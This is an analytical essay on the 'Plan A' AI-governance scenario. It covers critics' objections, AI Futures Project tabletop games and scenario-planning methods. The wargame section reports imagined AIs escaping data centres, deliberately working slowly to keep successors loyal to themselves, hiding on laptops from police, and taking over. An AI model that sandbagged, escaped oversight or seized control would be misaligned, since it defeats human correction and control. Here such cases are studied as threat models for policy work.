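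The threat to destroy data centres is central to the plan because it is meant to address this problem. Davidson doubts that either country would carry it out. If China caught America cheating, it could destroy America's data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race with its computers intact. Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, because America could quickly replace them. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up further behind. In 2040 it has a little over half as much computing power as America, but it would have a tenth as much if both sides had only the older chips they keep in storage.

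Kokotajlo thinks a collapse of the deal would be messy but no worse than never having made it, because the extra computing power would be gone and researchers would understand AI better. This is only true if somebody destroys the computing power, the step Davidson disputes.

Davidson would rather stop making chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He isn't sure that this is safer, because plentiful computing power allows large models that reason in readable text, and better algorithms leak more easily to secret projects. But countries that start his way can add chips later, while those that have built enormous data centres would be very reluctant to demolish them. He adds that the objection depends on how bad things look without a deal. If you think extinction is 99 per cent likely, a faster explosion can add little to the risk, but if you think it is 10 per cent likely, Plan A could make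 matters much worse.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that the plan gives each country the means to watch the other and wreck its data centres, but no procedure for settling disputes less drastically. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The president rings Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas with AI the warning would have to come from experts who disagree.

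In reply, one of the authors said that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that muddling through in the open would still be better than the present race. Kokotajlo's precedent, included in Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) highlights of the interview, is that America and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly during the Second World War, even though they didn't trust each other and the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. However, those two countries were already fighting the same enemy, while the countries involved in Plan A would first have to agree that uncontrolled AI is a common threat.

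1a3orn also doubts that China will think it needs a deal. America's best models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and its leaders may not expect to lose. The author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but thought it would strengthen America's. A third worry is that governments able to inspect the data centres could read nearly everything people ask an AI. The author answered that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private, and that the alternatives would be worse.

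These critics could raise such specific objections because the plan is written as a story. The story depicts a shouting match where a policy paper might have promised "a mechanism for resolving disputes", which would have been harder to object to.

### Premises and wishes

Many other critics reject the premise that superintelligence is near. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected their reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee on the "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be almost all-powerful and people, like Lee, who don't. Mowshowitz accepts the premise but says that anyone who rejects it should oppose the plan. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, thinks 50 per cent economic growth in 2032 is implausible because robots that can perform a task still have to become reliable, legal to use and part of how firms work.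 *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the growth forecast was explained at length and that he didn't engage with the explanation.

Krier also objects to the format. He thinks it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that mixing description, prediction and recommendation in one story makes it look more coherent than it is. The writers reply that coherence is hard to achieve, and that they often had to drop ideas they liked because these clashed with something else in the story. Both points can be true, because many plots are inconsistent but an author can still choose from plenty of consistent ones.

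The authors admit that they could have handled the mixing of recommendations and predictions better. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, but that there are grey areas. In the story, for example, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans. The authors would like equal dividends in the long run, but they wrote what they thought America would do. A reader could mistake the smaller dividend for advice, and nothing in the story would correct the mistake.

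Semafor thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The exercise assumes that America acts wisely, so this isn't a mistake in the story, but it limits what the story can show. A more damaging gap, found by a reader of the launch post, is that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies. By 2029 in the story, voters are alarmed, the companies are extremely powerful, and the president has emergency laws to use against them. A writer who asks whether everyone is following their incentives should explain why no president takes the companies over.

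### Letting other people play the parts

A single author has to imagine how every government and company would act, and will tend to make them do whatever suits the plot. In a tabletop exercise, a different player represents the interests of each. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 of these exercises. Players act as the American president, other governments and the heads of AI companies, and one person plays the AIs. Most games begin a few months before AI research is automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns.

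Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how the games usually go. America races China, the American companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are slow to realize what is happening, and the public is angry but achieves little. By the end, the players have typically put the AIs in charge of so much that the AIs could take over if they wanted to. Leaders often reverse course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late.

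Some games have produced events that a lone author might not have written. In one, AIs at several companies warned everybody that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the human chief executives told them to go faster. In another, a player looking after the interests of misaligned AIs had them deliberately work slowly, because they couldn't work out how to make the next generation loyal to themselves. Agent-4 and Sable both solve that problem in their stories.

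Three or four games have also ended in much the same unexpected position. Most of the world's data centres are off, and an international body is working out how to restart them safely. America, China or both have a secret project with a small number of smuggled chips. The rogue AI whose escape caused the shutdown is moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. The organisers ran out of time in each of these games, so nobody knows who would have won.

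About ten games have started from an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. These have gone much better on average, but they have still gone wrong in several ways. In roughly two games, the players limited computing power without making research public. They learned little about alignment in the extra years this gave them, and then a new American administration removed the limits and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

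These results are more useful as a source of ideas than as estimates of how often each outcome would occur. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so the share of games that end in takeover depends on that choice. Kokotajlo was also counting from memory. Even if exactly three of ten Plan A games had failed, and the games were a fair sample, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Most of the games resembled *AI 2027*, but this only weakly confirms the story, because some of the games were part of the research for it.

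Intelligence Rising, a role-play that Shahar Avin helped create, provides a partial check from outside the group. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and facilitators decide the results of their actions. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, that cybersecurity was crucial, and that sudden crises could completely change the situation. These findings come from the facilitators' experience rather than controlled measurement, and their game is also about a race. Still, the players' difficulty in maintaining agreements supports Davidson's and 1a3orn's concern that the deal in Plan A might not hold.

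### Choosing a set of futures

A game that begins just before AI automates research can't show what a policy would do if AI stalled, however many times people play it. The short scenarios written as alternatives to Plan A have the same limitation. They cover an unrestrained race, a slightly slower race, sabotage of China's AI and a complete shutdown, but all of them start in the same world and differ in what America decides to do. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asks for competing scenarios from people with other plans, since a plan that nobody has worked through in detail is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Those scenarios would add to the policies being compared, whereas scenario planning in the tradition of Shell's planners is meant to widen the range of circumstances considered.

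One way to prepare for several futures is to choose the main uncertainties before writing any story. Britain's Government Office for Science used five for its AI 2030 scenarios: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the state of international relations. If each had just three possible outcomes, there would be 243 possible futures. The office wrote up five, including one in which AI disappoints. An author who started with a plot might have left that one out because it has few dramatic events.

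The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also derived five futures from chosen parameters. It constructed them with a systematic procedure, and its staff and senior fellows then assessed the results. An independent group of experts criticised the drafts in structured sessions, and the centre sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Such feedback can catch mistakes, but if every group consults the same few people, their sets of futures may become more alike.

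The wording of a request for scenarios affects the range of outcomes they cover. In a 2025 experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues found that asking people for "surprising" outcomes drew more extreme values than asking for "plausible" ones. Planners usually define a scenario as something plausible, so they may be narrowing their range without noticing. More extreme values aren't necessarily more accurate, but for testing a plan, a range that is too narrow is a worse mistake than one that is too wide, because a plan that fails only in extreme conditions will pass the test.

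### Testing a policy against the whole set

Planners can test a policy against several futures by keeping it the same and asking what it would achieve in each one, what it would cost and who would try to evade it. The table gives brief answers for three policies in four invented futures. Each answer is a judgment that might change if the story were worked out in more detail.

| Policy | Fast automation of AI research in a close race | Gradual loss of human influence | Slow progress, with criminals misusing AI | AI progress stalls |
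|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers pay for the damage their AI causes | Little effect, since companies fear their rivals more | Helps with particular harms, not with lost influence | Large benefit | Small cost |
| Pause development now, under a verified US–China deal | Large benefit if it starts in time and holds | Buys time, but people can still hand power to existing AI | Keeps stronger models from criminals, not existing ones | Large cost for nothing |
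| Build verification equipment now and decide on a pause later | Makes a late deal quicker and cheaper | Little effect | Little effect | Wastes a few billion dollars |

Someone who had read only *AI 2027* would see just the first column and might dismiss liability altogether, while someone worried mainly about crime might rely on it alone. Like Shell's "phantom" scenarios, the last column shows how much people would regret having prepared.

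The table is enough to rule out a policy that does badly in every future, but choosing between policies that do well in different futures requires probabilities. Suppose, in invented units, that a pause now gains 100 in the first future and loses 20 in each of the others. It is worthwhile only if the first future has a probability above one in six. Suppose the equipment costs 1 in every future and is worth 20 in the first, because it makes a late deal easier. It is worthwhile if that future has a probability above one in twenty. A sceptic who gives fast automation a 10 per cent chance and a worried reader who gives it 30 per cent would disagree about the pause, but both should want to build the equipment.
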